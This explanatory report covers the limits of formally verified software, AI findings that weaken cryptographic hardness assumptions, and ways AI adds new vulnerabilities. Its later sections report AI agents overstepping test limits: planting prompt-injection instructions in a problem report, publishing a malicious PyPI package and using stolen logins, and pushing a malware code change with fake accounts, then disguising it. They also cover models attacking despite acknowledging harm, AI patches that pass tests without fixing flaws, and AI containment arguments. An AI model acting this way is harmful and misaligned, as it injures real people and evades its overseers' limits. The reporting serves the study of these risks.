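Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (February 2026) described an error in libcrux, a verified encryption library from the company Cryspen. The library's mathematical specification of ML-KEM, a new encryption standard meant to resist quantum computers, had gotten one of the standard's calculations wrong since its first version in August 2024. A proof that the code matched the specification should have exposed this at once. But the developers had put that part on a list of modules whose proofs the verification tool accepts without checking, while the project's status page listed it as verified. The running code apparently did not contain the mistake, so users may have been safe, but for a year and a half they had less assurance than they thought.

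*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes a similar case. A computer scientist believed he had solved a famous problem because Lean accepted most of his proof, but a proof with a gap does not establish its theorem.

A specification can also be correct but leave something out. In 2005 researchers proved that the procedure by which a device joins a protected Wi-Fi network keeps the key secret. Twelve years later Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could trick a device into installing the same key twice. This restarted a counter, so the device encrypted new messages with digits it had already used, which can let an attacker read them. The key stayed secret, as proved, but the specification did not require that a device install it only once.

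The New York Times reporter Cade Metz raises the same problem for the new start-ups, which need someone to specify how an application should behave before an AI can verify it. AI might write the specifications too, but June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who both worked on seL4 and now run the company Proofcraft, warn in Inc. Russia's report that this could give developers a false sense of security. An AI that bases a specification on flawed code may record the flaw as intended behaviour, and then prove that the program meets the specification.

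In an experiment reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs with 21 known logic bugs, which are bugs that break a rule the program should follow. When the model had to work out the rule from the code, it found 11 of the bugs by reviewing the code and 8 by writing informal correctness proofs. When the researchers supplied the rule, it found 20 and 21, respectively. The test was generous because it used rules that people knew to be relevant. Still, it suggests that a good specification helps even without a formal proof, and that AI often fails to guess what the specification should contain.

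#### Code outside the proof

A program that has been proved correct still runs alongside unproved code. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, describes a Claude agent's attack on a version of the common compression library zlib that was proved correct in Lean. The agent ran the program 105 million times with a fuzzer. It found no memory errors in the application's own code, but it found two bugs outside what the proofs cover. One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program uses, so it could affect other proved programs.

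Bugs in checking tools matter for the same reason. In December 2026 Help Net Security reported that Anthropic's researchers had found new flaws in the Rust compiler, which many programmers rely on to rule out memory errors, and in the eBPF verifier, a part of Linux that inspects small add-on programs before the kernel runs them. They also found a flaw in Caliptra, a security component built into chips, that could have let the chip run unverified firmware. Other software relies on these tools' checks much as it would on a proof checker like Lean's kernel, and a single flaw in one of them can undo a guarantee for everything that depends on it.

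Sometimes people prove a design correct and then write code that departs from it. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes this happening in the Monad blockchain, where a proof caught problems in the design but could miss those that arose when the code diverged from the proved model. For another feature, the team proved the code itself and found an error that an ordinary review by Claude had missed. Category Labs also verified concurrent parts of Monad, so the restriction to one thread in Anthropic's project isn't a limit on proof in general.

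Chaudhuri and his co-authors limit how much must be trusted without proof. Their 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules for the processor, 0.4% as many. Their system accepts an agent's proof only if Lean's kernel can check it against a specification that people have approved. People can read 26,000 lines but not 6.5 million, though a mistake in the 26,000 would undermine the proofs that rest on them. The security of Signal's encryption also depends on unproved assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

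#### Hardware and physical leaks

The machine model assumes that memory keeps what a program stores in it. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge. In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues found that repeatedly reading one row of cells can flip bits in the rows next to it. This effect, now called Rowhammer, appeared in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. A year later, Google researchers used it to take over a computer's kernel from an ordinary program. Manufacturers added protections, but in 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich and Google still flipped bits in recent DDR5 memory.

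A program that is correct in every line can still fail if an attack changes its data from outside the program. To do this, an attacker usually has to run their own program on the same machine first, which is easy on a shared cloud computer and hard on a well-guarded server.

A proof can also miss leaks that come from timing. seL4's developers proved that the kernel stops programs from reading each other's data, but the proof's model did not include time. In 2014 David Cock and colleagues, working with the kernel's developers, measured the timing leaks that the model left out. Programs on one computer share a small, fast memory called a cache, and one program's activity changes how quickly another can fetch its data. By timing this, a program could pick up information that the kernel was supposed to keep from it. The researchers spent 2,000 hours on measurements because, they said, timing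 was still beyond the reach of formal analysis. A better model can include some of these effects, but only those that people already know about.

#### Settings and people

Proved software can also be safe under one configuration and open under another. The best illustration comes from ordinary projects rather than proved ones, in TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*. Anthropic had Claude examine the settings of 25 major open-source projects. In one of them, a setting required clients to prove their identity with a certificate. A second setting should only have delayed that check but cancelled it, and nobody noticed for 21 years. Across the projects, Claude found 162 combinations of settings that the software accepted although the documentation didn't explain what they should do. Nobody had decided how the software should behave in those cases, so there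 was no correct behaviour to prove.

People can expose secrets by mistake. In March 2025 the US national security adviser accidentally added a journalist to a Signal group in which officials were discussing air strikes on Yemen. The encryption worked, but the journalist could read the plans because he was a member of the group. Google's proof would not have prevented this, even if it had existed then.

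An AI attacker can target most of these gaps. Models are already good at finding mistakes in the unproved code around a proof, and they can compare a specification with the standard it should follow.

### The argument from undecidability

Some people think proof is hopeless because of a result from the theory of computation: no program can take any other program and always answer correctly whether it will ever read past the end of a list. Suppose such a program existed, called Check. A programmer could then write another program, Contrary, that runs Check on Contrary's own code. If Check answers "safe", Contrary reads past the end of a list. If Check answers "unsafe", Contrary stops without reading anything. Check is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

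In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether what that program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Real computers have limited memory, so in principle a checker could go through every state they can be in. But a machine with a single kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states, which is far too many to check.

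In a 2023 paper, the security researcher Jonathan Spring used the theory of computation to argue that undiscovered vulnerabilities are, for practical purposes, unlimited. He recommended focusing on fast patching and resilient systems instead of trying to find every flaw. His advice is reasonable for most existing software, which wasn't written with proof in mind. But Rice's theorem doesn't imply that any particular program has a flaw, or that people can't prove it has none. For example, the proof for the bank's adding function took two steps, and the proof for seL4 took 200,000 lines.

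In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues imagined a containment program that predicts whether an AI would harm people and halts it if so. If the AI is a program that runs another program to the end and then does something harmful, the containment program must determine whether that other program ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can determine this, so perfect containment of every possible program is impossible.

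Jaime Sevilla and John Burden, replying on behalf of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objected that a procedure can be useful without judging every possible program, because people can choose to build and run programs they can show to be safe.

This reply seems right. A checker that may return "don't know" escapes the contradiction because it can refuse to let Contrary run. The eBPF verifier in Linux works this way, and it rejects some harmless programs that it can't verify. The flaw that Anthropic found in it was an ordinary, correctable programming mistake, unrelated to undecidability.

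The reply doesn't provide a way to apply this to an existing AI system. A large neural network consists of billions of numbers set by training, and nobody has a precise specification of what it should do, let alone a proof. A rule that admitted only proved programs would exclude all of today's leading models.

### Proof against a superintelligence

In a 2023 paper, *Provably Safe Systems*, Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro suggest having a powerful AI write an ordinary program together with a proof that the program meets a specification humans chose. People would run the program only if a simple checker accepted the proof, and they wouldn't need to prove anything about the AI's neural network. The checker can be simple even though finding the proof may take enormous intelligence, so people could use the work of an AI that they neither understand nor trust. Tegmark and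 Omohundro also want hardware that operates only if it receives a valid proof that its safety conditions hold.

The Anthropic and Google projects have made the first half of this look much more practical than it did in 2023. Claude's proofs are already far too long for people to read, but they are trustworthy because the kernel checks them.

Extending proof to the physical world is much harder. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that proofs work on fully specified sets of rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set. Even with complete rules, guaranteeing an AI's effects in the real world would require accurate data about the starting conditions. For example, a proof that nobody can open a lock without its key would have to cover drills, acids and tools not yet invented, as well as the quality of the steel in that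 particular lock.

A commenter on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* replied that engineers already ground their models in fundamental physics, that Lean can express all the mathematics involved, and that a chemical physics group had begun writing its theories in Lean. This meets part of the objection, since engineers build bridges using incomplete models and generous safety margins. But a bridge doesn't face an opponent searching for a load the engineers left out, and writing physics in Lean doesn't supply the measurements that Dickson says a prover would lack.

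Tegmark and Omohundro's approach therefore looks strongest for things that happen inside a computer. People can hope to prove that a program running in an isolated environment can send data out through only one channel, provided the hardware works correctly, but they can't prove that the person reading the output won't follow instructions in it.

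## What happens when AI weakens the mathematics behind encryption

Nearly all encryption in use, including Signal's, depends on hardness assumptions. In 2026, AI systems showed that some of these assumptions were weaker than experts had thought, including some that internet security relies on today.

### Why people trust encryption without a proof

When a customer logs in to her bank, public-key cryptography lets her laptop and the bank's server agree on a secret key over a network that anyone might be watching. It relies on a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse without a secret. RSA, one of the oldest methods, uses multiplication. Anyone can multiply 83 by 97 and get 8,051, but someone who sees only 8,051 has to search for the two factors. In RSA-2048, a version that banks use, the product has 617 digits and only the bank knows its factors.

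Nobody has proved that finding the factors is hard, so RSA has no guarantee like the one-time pad's. A proof would also settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Factors are easy to check, so if no fast method can find them, the answer is no.

Cryptographers trust a method when capable people have tried hard to break it and failed. A large enough quantum computer, which calculates using quantum physics, would break RSA, but nobody has built one yet. NIST spent ten years choosing replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, and invited experts to attack the candidates. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), one candidate, SIKE, could be broken in an hour on a laptop. Nobody has proved that the surviving methods are secure. The White House's instructions to federal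 agencies, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), describe them as "believed to be sufficiently secure".

A failed attack is stronger evidence that a cipher is secure when the attacker was more likely to find a weakness. Suppose a cipher has a 5% chance of containing a serious weakness. If a team that would find such a weakness 80% of the time searches and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. If the team would find it only 10% of the time, the chance falls to about 4.5%.

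In Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, worries about public-key methods. He writes that they depend on a handful of mathematical problems, and that too few people have studied even the older ones for anyone to be certain that no better attacks exist. He is less worried about symmetric ciphers such as AES, which two sides use once they share a key, because their designers deliberately make them messy and hard to untangle.

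### What OpenAI and Anthropic found

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the joint statement, which OpenAI published, the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies said that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected and that the public faces no immediate threat. They had told the US government before the announcement. Both are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, a change they had expected to take several more years.

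Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had warned that the discoveries by AI companies, together with progress in quantum computing, were a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. On the same day, the NSA and two other government offices said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. Both statements can be true if the danger is real but some way off, or if it is near but limited to a few systems.

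MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* presented the NSA's advice as a response to research on post-quantum methods that Anthropic had published on 30 November. The companies later clarified that the government's warning referred to the undisclosed weaknesses, which are unrelated to that research.

The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The centre also saw no immediate threat. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that its head, Richard Horne, advised organisations with sensitive data to migrate faster but stay measured.

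The companies have not named the algorithms, described their methods or said exactly when they made the discoveries. They have not said how much weaker the algorithms are, or whether an attack would need a quantum computer. The advice to adopt post-quantum standards suggests that the weaknesses are in older public-key methods, which are mainly what the standards replace. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048.

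There are good reasons for secrecy, but it makes the companies' reassurance hard to check. It can also feed rumours, as it did before Anthropic's November papers came out, when people claimed online that a laboratory had cracked RSA-2048. Elon Musk said he had heard this from several people, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*, but the rumours did not prove true.

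The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) notes that they appear to be continuing. The companies argue, crediting the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses.

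### How large a weakness has to be

The most important missing fact is how large the weaknesses are. Suppose a bank encrypts its records with a cipher that has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, the usual number for AES, and an attacker can test a billion billion keys per second. Someone then discovers a shortcut that reduces the number of guesses the attacker needs.

| Guesses needed | How much faster the shortcut makes the attack | Time to make them all |
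|---|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ | No shortcut | About 10 trillion years |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 268 million times | About 40,000 years |
| 2⁸⁰ | 281 trillion times | About two weeks |
| 2⁶⁴ | 18 billion billion times | About 18 seconds |

A shortcut that made an attack 268 million times faster would alarm any cryptographer, but the bank's customers would be as safe as before. If someone then made the attack another million times faster, the attacker could read everything in two weeks. The danger also depends on who is attacking and how long the information must stay secret. After the first shortcut alone, a government with a thousand such machines could make the remaining 2¹⁰⁰ guesses in 40 years. A PIN would no longer matter by then, but exposure might still endanger a spy.

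An attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, shows the same effect in a real design. A digital signature lets a computer check who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that the AI model Mythos Preview had found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The attack uses a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had used before. Green points out that the rest of the attack applies known tools more thoroughly than people had.

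The estimated number of operations needed to attack HAWK's smallest key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, and the working code runs in a few hours. The designers had made that key deliberately weak and offered it as a challenge. For the two larger keys, The Hacker News (2026) reports that the estimates fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸². At a billion billion operations a second, 2¹⁰⁸ operations would still take about ten million years.

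The attack still led HAWK's designers to withdraw it, as The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) reports. They could have restored its strength by doubling the size of its keys, but that would have made it less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction. The attack did not harm the public because nobody was using HAWK yet.

Mythos Preview also improved an attack on AES by a factor of 200 to 800, but only on a version that scrambles the data seven times instead of the usual ten or more. Even then, the attacker would need about 2⁸⁹ operations, after getting the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice.

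The security of RSA also depends on the size of its key. In September an Anthropic engineer used Claude to help factor the 896-bit number in an RSA challenge, which took about ten days on thousands of powerful chips. By the standard estimate for the best published factoring method, RSA-2048 needs tens of billions of times as much work, which would take the same chips about a billion years.

### Assumptions that were false but changed little

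Sometimes an assumption turns out to be false and almost nothing happens. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams presented an algorithm discovered by Claude that refuted two well-known hardness assumptions (*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*).

The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, and after decades of failed attempts many researchers assumed that no method could lower the exponent 2. The other problem, all-pairs shortest paths, is to find the shortest route between every pair of places on a map. Its textbook method takes about *n*³ steps, and researchers made the same assumption about the exponent 3. Claude's algorithm lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

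For a list of a billion numbers, the old 3SUM method takes 10¹⁸ steps, or one second on the attacker's machine. Going by the exponents alone, the new method would save about 16 milliseconds, and it would halve the time only for a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The exponents also leave out overhead, which would probably make the new method slower on any list that fits in a computer.

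No widely used encryption depends on either assumption. But researchers had the same kind of evidence for them as for many encryption methods, which is that clever people had tried for decades to disprove or break them and failed. "The hypotheses were made to be tested", Alman and Vassilevska Williams write. Six weeks after the first algorithm appeared, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) explained a different 3SUM algorithm in about five pages and extended it to refute the corresponding assumption for any odd number of terms.

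Another refutation that month came closer to cryptography. The Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that the work needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with the number of yes-or-no choices in them. Models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately disproved it. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, asked OpenAI whether this endangered encryption. The company had checked and was reasonably sure that it did not, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026). Yet IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) mentions that by the end of November, new attacks on some post-quantum mathematics had built on OpenAI's result. These attacks run on ordinary computers and take only slightly less than exponential time.

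That mathematics concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two of the new US standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use "structured" lattices, whose extra regularity makes them efficient. A long-standing worry is that attackers might exploit that regularity too. The cr.yp.to blog (2026), by the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, quotes the designers of Kyber, the original form of ML-KEM, who based their security analysis on the fact that the best known attacks did not use the structure.

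In the research published on 30 November, Anthropic's unreleased model found a quantum algorithm that attacks some structured lattices and, for very large ones, is faster than any earlier method. At the sizes in use, it is much slower than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that, according to researchers who reviewed the work, it would need at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, more than there are atoms in the universe. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, the attack is impractical partly because it gains its advantage as the individual blocks of a lattice grow, while ML-KEM and ML-DSA become stronger by adding more blocks of the same size.

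A cryptocurrency executive dismissed the result in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). That is fair for anyone deciding whether to trust a bank's website today. But Anthropic says the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, and the review group expects people to improve the attack soon. Neither knows whether an improved attack will ever work at the sizes in use. The group still wants organisations to move to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older methods with far fewer resources. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*, it also recommends hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both.

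### Was the encryption ever secure?

Someone who believes the strict claim can point out that AI did not change the mathematics. If the bank's cipher has a shortcut now, it had one on the day the bank installed it, and a spy who thought of it then could have read the same records. On this view, the cipher was never secure in the strongest sense, so AI has not broken a secure system.

This is correct, but it would not have helped the bank. Before the discovery, any expert the bank's security officer asked would have said the cipher was secure. The strict claim would not have warned her either, since it does not identify flawed systems in advance. Experts went from recommending the system to wanting it replaced solely because of what AI found.

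Cryptographers could fairly reply that they never promised certainty. Internet policy researcher Mallory Knodel makes this point in *How to Respond* (December 2026), writing that cryptography "is designed around the possibility of its own obsolescence" and that weakening a hardness assumption does not necessarily break the standards built on it. Designers choose keys much longer than they seem to need, and NIST began looking for replacements long before anyone could build the quantum computer that would make them necessary. These precautions did prepare people for bad news. But people take them because a trusted cipher may have an undiscovered flaw, whereas people usually repeat the strict claim to suggest that there is little to worry about.

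The practical claim is weaker here, because defenders cannot fully fix a broken cipher. A patch for the bank's login page closes the hole, but a new cipher protects only messages sent afterward. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, and defenders cannot re-encrypt those copies. Some devices also use cryptography to check their built-in software, and owners may be unable to update that check after buying them.

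The same AI systems can also give people better reasons to trust encryption. Three of Anthropic's four lattice papers increased its confidence in lattices without the extra structure. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT and a member of the review group, told NPR that attacks by the best AI models are the only thing that would make people trust cryptography more. By the earlier arithmetic, a failed search by a strong searcher is much better evidence of security than one by a weak searcher, but other people can use that evidence only if they learn of the search. Another member of the group, Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan, has asked AI companies to report the attacks that failed as well as those that worked. Unless they do, outsiders cannot tell a cipher that has withstood months of attack by the best models from one that no model has tried to break.

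## How AI systems add vulnerabilities that were not there before

AI weakened a cipher without changing it, but the case that AI creates vulnerabilities is stronger when something in the system changes. Suppose the bank keeps a complete copy of its system from 1 January, including the code, settings and staff rules. If an attacker who breaks in on 1 March could have broken into the January copy the same way, AI at most found the flaw. Otherwise, someone or something added the flaw between those dates.

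AI can add a vulnerability to a secure system by writing flawed code, by becoming a component that attackers can manipulate, by tampering with software its operators trust, or by persuading people to grant access.

### Code that AI writes

If an AI assistant makes a mistake while writing a new login page for the bank, the January copy doesn't contain that mistake. Human programmers add flaws too, so it also matters whether AI adds more than they would.

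*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), an early test of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, used tasks where it is easy to make serious security mistakes, and about 40% of the resulting programs were vulnerable. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) cites this test and an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to think their code was secure.

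*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites two newer figures. Veracode reported that 45% of AI-written samples failed security tests, but it sells tools for checking code. The researchers Schreiber and Tippe found a detectable weakness in 12.1% of 7,703 files that developers had credited to AI. They had no human code for comparison, so their figure can't show whether people would have done better.

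Two studies from 2026 compare AI-written code with code written by people. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) collected 787,562 functions (small, self-contained pieces of a program) that people had written for open-source projects in Python, Java and C. They gave a short description of each function's purpose to models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen, which wrote their own versions. The researchers then ran the same security scanner over both sets. The AI versions were about half as long, and the researchers think this is because the models left out things that people had included, such as error handling and input checks.

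Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, examined AI-generated code that developers had kept. They found it by searching GitHub for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT", then matched each piece with human code of similar length from the same project, written before the project's first known use of AI. Their scanner raised 10.04 warnings per thousand lines of AI code and 13.56 per thousand lines of human code. The rates for high-risk warnings were almost equal, at 0.514 and 0.52.

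The two studies point in opposite directions for each language they share:

| Language | AI versions written from a description (Improta and colleagues) | AI code that developers kept (Mao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Python | More warnings than human code, and more severe ones | Fewer high-risk warnings |
| Java | More warnings than human code, and more severe ones | Fewer high-risk warnings |
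| C | Fewer severe memory-safety warnings | More high-risk warnings |

Developers who review and edit AI code before keeping it probably remove some flaws, which could explain the better results for Python and Java in real projects, but not why results for C got worse. The studies used different scanners, and shorter C functions may have less room for memory errors. Warnings are also a rough guide to vulnerabilities, since about half of those that Mao and colleagues counted concerned code that does nothing, such as unused variables. Developers who label their AI code may also be more careful than most.

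Most of the models in both studies are now old. Improta and colleagues also tried the much newer Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks, and the scanner raised security warnings on about a third of them. But they had picked the tasks from the functions most prone to problems, so this is not the rate for ordinary code.

AI can add many flaws because it writes so much code, even if that code is no worse per line than human code. The evidence doesn't show that AI code in real projects is worse. At the rates Mao and colleagues measured, a million lines of human code would produce about 520 high-risk warnings, and ten million lines of AI code would produce about 5,140.

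This refutes the common saying that AI only finds flaws that already exist, but not the strict claim, which only concerns systems without flaws. The mistake in the code is new, even if the bank can be blamed for accepting the code without checking it properly.

### Patches that AI writes

An AI patch can leave the old flaw open or introduce a new one. Suppose a bank's login code has room for a username of 256 characters, and a tester reports that a name of 5,000 characters crashes it. An AI writes a patch that rejects any name longer than 1,000 characters. The reported crash stops and ordinary customers can still log in, so the bank's tests pass. But a name of 300 characters still overflows the space. *Not Just Any Example* (2026) warns that a patch can pass the available tests without removing the security flaw.

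*Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) tested 319 AI-written patches for 64 known flaws in Java programs. Each patch had to stop a demonstration of the flaw and keep the program working. 24.8% did both, and 51.4% did neither. The models were much better at keeping programs working, with an average score of 0.83 out of 1, than at removing the flaw, where they averaged 0.25. None of the patches for input-validation flaws worked, compared with 45% of those for infinite loops.

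*Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) cites a similar test in which the best of twelve models fixed five of 23 flaws in Python programs. It also cites a comparison across more than 20,000 programming tasks, in which Llama 3.3, a downloadable model from Meta, introduced about nine times as many vulnerabilities as human developers did.

Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, and the best models are now far more capable. Claude has since repaired open-source libraries and proved that the repaired versions don't crash, which would rule out the partial fix in the login example. The older results still matter for organisations that use cheaper models and check patches only with their ordinary tests. A partial fix can be worse than no fix, because the bank marks the flaw as closed and stops looking at it.

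### Assistants that obey what they read

Ordinary software keeps its programmers' instructions apart from the data it handles. If someone sends a bank an email that says "change this customer's address", the mail server stores the message without acting on it.

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. Suppose the bank installs an AI assistant that reads customers' emails and can change their account details. An attacker can then put instructions for the assistant into an email, and the assistant may follow them. This attack is called prompt injection.

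The January copy has no assistant, so the same email does nothing there. By installing the assistant, the bank gave anyone who can email it a possible way into its systems, even if all its other software is correct.

AI agents have tried prompt injection on real people. In July 2026, an agent that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing targeted a developer who used an AI coding assistant. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the agent hid instructions for the assistant in a problem report it filed on one of the developer's projects. A student investigating the agent's other activity noticed the instructions. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the agents' attempts as unsuccessful.

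One agent did succeed with a less hostile approach. It left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. These agents already had the same goal, so the messages helped them rather than hijacking them. Still, they acted on text that a stranger had left on the internet, which is the behaviour that prompt injection exploits. Cases like these can't show how often an attack would succeed.

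The bank can reduce the danger by limiting what the assistant may do, for example by letting it only draft changes that a clerk has to approve. A successful injection then produces only a strange draft, which the clerk can reject. A proof could establish that the software around the assistant enforces this limit, but not how the model will respond to a given email.

An assistant able to change accounts on a stranger's word was a flaw from the day the bank installed it, as someone who accepts the strict claim would say. But that means the bank introduced the flaw by installing the AI.

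### The package that Mythos 5 published

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic searched its own security tests for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, bringing the total to seven runs, and said it had found no others as severe in a search of about 481 million transcripts.

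The incident that worries Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. The model had to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve hidden information. Its instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the test. As is usual in such tests, the safeguards that stop released models from hacking were off.

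A document inside the simulation told the fictional company's new staff to install a software package that did not exist. Mythos 5 created a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public library where most Python programmers get their software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had installed and run it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs packages to check them for malware. The package sent some of the company's login details to Mythos 5, which used them to get into one of its databases.

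Early in the run, the model had written in its reasoning that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then concluded that everything was simulated, partly because the machines showed the year as 2026. In July Anthropic accepted this explanation and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how reliably a model acts as people intend).

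By September Anthropic had changed its mind, and it now says it should not have inferred what the model believed from what the model wrote. Its researchers restarted the model from various points in the run with clearer evidence that the internet was real, and it kept taking offensive actions until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

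The strict claim holds up well here. The January copy of the security company's scanner already ran strangers' code on a machine that held working login details, so anyone's malicious package could have stolen them. Mythos 5 exploited this misplaced trust without knowing that the company existed. The practical claim holds up less well, because the company had not noticed the break-in when Anthropic contacted it.

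### The code change that a maintainer refused

AISI's incident took place between 25 and 28 July 2026. The institute, which tests AI models for the British government, was running seven models on two simulated networks, 122 runs in all. It had given the agents internet access to measure what a capable attacker could do, and had switched off the developers' safeguards. A mistake in the instructions for some runs also made the task look impossible to complete without going beyond its intended scope.

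In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations. Mythos 5, which AISI used in 43 of the 122 runs, took 17 of these actions. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that AISI used in 35 runs, took the other two.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 wrongly linked a real open-source project to its target. It offered the project a code change containing malware and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. When a student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned publicly that the change was malicious, the agent edited its code to look harmless and used a second account to vouch for the first. The maintainer refused the change. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although the agent briefly gained access to the isolated environment where the student tested the code, according to the technical report that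 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes.

People have done this more successfully. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems use. The contributor who planted it had spent about two years earning the maintainer's trust, while other accounts pressed the maintainer to hand over more control. The Mythos 5 agent was much clumsier, but its attempt took less than a day and a half.

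If the maintainer had accepted the change, everyone who installed the next version would have had a security hole that was not in their January copy. That would have been a new vulnerability by almost any definition.

Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and missing safeguards. That is a fair criticism of the test, but later experiments suggest that the model's behaviour was also to blame. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the moment before the agent submitted the malicious change, using simulated tools and no internet, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. When they asked Mythos 5 directly, it usually agreed that an attack would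 be out of scope and harm a real person. When they let it continue the task, it attacked every time. Even with a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 attempts.

Five of the six other models tested also attacked frequently in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would cause harm. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, possibly in part because its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be under test. Anthropic's own replays showed a wider gap between models. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, and three other models did so in 0 to 13%, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

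AISI also ran simulations with three OpenAI models, and the newer models completed supply-chain attacks more often. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the oldest model, GPT-5.5, never completed one. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and the newest, GPT-6 Astra, in 29.2%. GPT-6 Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the test to listed local systems. A weakness of all these simulations is that a model may behave differently if it detects that it is in a simulation.

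### People who can be persuaded

SC Media reports that the student who exposed the malicious change didn't realise he was arguing with an AI agent, and that he began to doubt his conclusion after both accounts had replied. He then ran the code in isolation, used Claude to help him assess it, and confirmed that he had been right. The agent had also emailed two developers under false identities to get them to run malicious files. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

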